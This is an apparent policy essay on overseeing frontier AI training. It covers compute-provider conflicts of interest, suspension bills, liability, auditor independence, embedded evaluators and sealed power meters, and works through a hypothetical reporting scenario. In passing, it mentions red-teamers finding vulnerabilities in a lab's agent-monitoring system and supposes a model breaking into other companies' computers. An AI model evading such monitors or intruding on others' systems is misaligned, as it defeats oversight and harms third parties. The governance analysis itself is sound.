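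The suspension began ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that appeared to rule out such powers. The order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. According to National Law Review, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days. Trump shelved that draft after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others campaigned against it.

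The June order also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This limits only what officials can do under the order itself. They can still use export law, and Congress can still pass a licensing statute. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the framework. Outsiders can't easily judge how it has worked since, because the benchmark is secret. Early on, Senator Bernie Sanders thought the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubted that the framework was truly voluntary and feared that officials would use it to control much more than security.

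A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in the autumn would set clearer rules for suspending a model. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to order a suspension, which the judge could grant only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. No other department could suspend a model's development or use. A cloud provider that followed such an order would have a strong defence if its customer sued for breach of contract.

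The draft's weakness is the word "imminent", because a court could hardly find that a half-trained model was about to kill 50 people if nobody knew what the model could do. The draft also comes from a company that it would regulate. A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would license independent bodies to verify developers' safety work and let the government halt dangerous models. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes such verification, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent. The bill's Republican sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December.

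### Liability and safe harbour

Lawmakers could leave the decision with the provider but hold it liable if it ignored specified warning signs and the model then caused harm. Victims could then sue the provider as well as the developer.

Liability alone would have to be enormous to outweigh the interests described earlier. Suspending Anthropic would cost Amazon roughly $28.5 billion on the earlier estimate. If a suspension lowered the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, Amazon would have a financial reason to act only if it expected a disaster to cost it more than $2.85 trillion in damages. That is slightly more than the company was worth in mid-November. Liability works better for likely, moderate harms than for unlikely, catastrophic ones. It can also discourage providers from looking for problems unless the law treats wilful ignorance as knowledge, and it may make them turn away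 small developers that cannot afford insurance.

A safe harbour would protect a provider from lawsuits when it acts in good faith. US law already protects banks from claims by customers whose transactions they report as suspicious. Under a similar rule, compute providers would not have to fear paying damages for delaying a model, but a provider that had invested in the developer could still lose money on its shares.

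A safe harbour would also help a provider that suspended service to hurt a competitor. To qualify, a provider might have to give written reasons, notify a public body at once and show that it applied the same rule to its own models. The protection could lapse after two weeks unless the public body agreed that the suspension should continue.

### Internal walls and limits on ownership

A provider could give decisions about dangerous customers to a compliance unit that has no contact with the people who manage its investments. Its staff's pay would not depend on cloud sales or the value of the stake, and only independent directors could overrule it. In 2003 ten investment banks agreed to a similar separation between their stock analysts and their bankers, and to pay about $1.4 billion, after regulators accused them of letting the hope of banking fees influence analysts' recommendations.

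A wall between the oversight unit and the provider's commercial teams costs little, and it protects the developer because product teams would not see the usage records that the unit studied. It can keep a sales executive from pressuring a security engineer, but the engineer would still know that Amazon owns a large part of Anthropic, and the same chief executive could still run both sides. Much depends on whether the unit can act on its findings, because knowing of a problem was not enough at the rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied.

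A stricter rule would forbid a company from policing a developer in which it holds shares. Illinois already applies this principle to auditors. Under the engrossed version of SB 315, which predates the text the governor signed in July, a large developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The same rule for cloud providers would disqualify Amazon, Google and Microsoft from policing Anthropic.

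Lawmakers would then have to choose whether the provider gave up its investment or its policing role. Selling Amazon's full holding, worth about $305 billion, would take years and might make it harder for the next developer to raise money. Amazon would still have $11 billion a year in payments to protect, and a ban that covered only shares would encourage companies to use convertible notes or revenue-sharing deals instead. Taking away the policing role looks more practical. The provider would keep its stake, supply facts and carry out orders, but somebody else would interpret the facts.

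### Auditors and who appoints them

Illinois is the first of the three states to require independent audits. Under the engrossed text, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that it read them on site and take no notes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader move away from relying on developers' own accounts.

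However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can pick a more agreeable firm the following year. A public body could instead assign auditors at random from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers, much as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors. It would be difficult to find enough qualified people who had never worked for a frontier developer and did not hope to.

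The Illinois audit also tests only whether the developer has complied with the statute and its own published safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

Outside audits are voluntary at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a single page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

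The auditor has no power to stop anything. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) finds a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI audits and could gain from stricter rules for them, but the concern is reasonable.

Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord. It calls on "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" to adopt the four layers, which could include Amazon and Microsoft for their own models but does not cover renting computers to others. A signatory that ignores its promises could face a claim for deceptive practices. Arnold & Porter notes that the securities regulator could also pursue it for misleading investors if its shares are publicly traded, a risk that has applied to Anthropic since November.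 The accord suggests that Congress might eventually turn the steps into law. A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Anthropic went further than the accord in late 2026, when it gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams have (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). The access excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

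METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three planned levels. Evaluators on the middle level will see less but may publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit on the lowest level, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike METR, which is there at Anthropic's invitation, bank examiners work for the state and the bank cannot ask them to leave. The published terms also give METR no authority to stop a training run. In the days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

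METR has still produced work that a cloud provider could not. In its November assessment (IBTimes UK), METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmark tasks about 1.9 times faster since October 2025. It found no evidence that the models had made highly significant contributions on their own to the most important stages of training. METR (2026) also revised an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report and expected the company to make similar changes to its public version. This suggests that an evaluator can have some influence without formal power.

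OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, have already spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities (METR's *Updates*). Employee-level access to Anthropic also makes METR a more attractive target for attackers. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive (METR's *Updates*).

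### Measurements that do not depend on the provider

An inspector who relies on a provider's records has to trust that the provider has not altered them. A public body could avoid this by installing its own sealed power meters in large data centres and having them send it signed readings directly. Providers that train their own models would gain nothing by withholding information, so the method would cover Google's training of Gemini as easily as Anthropic's training of Claude.

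The meters would bring practical problems. The method that Kimpson and colleagues simulated had a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% a day, so 200 monitored buildings would produce about 73 false alarms a year, and somebody would have to investigate each one. An operator might also run chips from generators that bypassed the meter, so inspectors would need to visit the buildings.

Chips that attest to the software they run could supply more detail, but Amazon designs its own Trainium chips and Google its own TPUs, so with those chips the public body would again have to trust the host.

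### One training run under two designs

Suppose a developer begins a 90-day training run on 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the run passes 10²⁶ operations after about 29 days and ends at roughly 3.1 × 10²⁶. The law requires the developer to notify a public body of any run above 10²⁶ operations, but the developer has not done so. Its cloud provider owns a $305 billion stake in the developer, equal in value to Amazon's full holding in Anthropic.

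On day 15 the customer reaches half the threshold, and the provider's system raises an alert. The developer replies that it is running small experiments, but the power readings look like those of one large training job.

If the provider has discretion, it can now report the customer, suspend it or accept the explanation. Reporting might bring an investigation and lower the developer's value by, say, 0.1%, which would cost the provider $305 million. A suspension would cost it $15.2 billion, using the 5% fall assumed earlier. Accepting the explanation costs nothing for now, and nobody outside the two companies need ever learn about the alert. A conscientious provider might report anyway, but the public would have to rely on it to do so.

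Suppose the provider must report within five days of learning that a customer is likely to pass the threshold. Its report arrives by day 20, nine days before the run passes the threshold and 70 days before the run ends. The public body finds no matching notice from the developer and demands an explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the body can ask a court to halt the run.

The provider still has a reason to stay silent, so the size of the penalty matters. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run is worth $540 million in rent. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal allowed a civil penalty of twice the value of the transaction, or $1.08 billion here. Silence would save the provider money only if the chance of discovery was below about 28%. The chance should be higher than that, because developers have to publish information about a frontier model when they release it, and officials could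 then check whether the host had reported the run.

The same penalty would not persuade the provider to suspend the run. Even if discovery were certain, $1.08 billion is only a fourteenth of the $15.2 billion the provider would expect to lose by suspending it. A law can therefore make an investor report with a fairly small penalty, but would need a far larger one to make it suspend a run. This is a strong argument for leaving the decision on suspension to a public body.

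Mandatory reporting could still fail in this case if the public body had too few staff to read the report before day 90. Discretion would be better if the model started breaking into other companies' computers on day 16, because the provider's engineers could cut it off within minutes. A reporting law should therefore leave that emergency power in place.

### Surveillance, concentrated power and movement abroad

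Any of these designs that involves the state gives it a list of who is training large models, where and when. Officials could use the list to favour some companies or harass others, and a system built for frontier models could later spread to ordinary customers. Supporters can reply that the reports would contain only totals, and the law could require a court order for anything more and set a date for deleting old records. These limits would reduce the danger, but knowing which data centre a developer depended on would still help a government that wanted to punish that developer.

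The power to suspend is more worrying than the list. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in early 2026 showed that officials may put pressure on a developer for being too cautious. Such a government would be tempted to misuse a single agency that could switch off any frontier run. Requiring a judge's approval, public reasons and a quick appeal would make abuse harder. But without a public procedure, the same power remains with a few cloud companies, which publish no reasons and sometimes compete with their customers.

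Smaller providers may object that compliance costs would strengthen the hyperscalers. Heim and colleagues expected the effect on competition to be limited, because the rules would apply only to providers with very large AI infrastructure and customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Their argument is convincing for reporting, which needs little beyond billing records, but less so for audits and sealed meters, whose fixed costs would be a greater burden on a neocloud than on Amazon.

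Developers might also move their training runs to countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. A law can reduce the incentive to move by applying to the provider or the market rather than the data center's location. The EU AI Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever the developer trained them. Under the engrossed Illinois text, from January 2027 a large developer will need a current disclosure statement to deploy a frontier model in the state. Neither rule would cover a developer that trained a model abroad and kept it for its own use.
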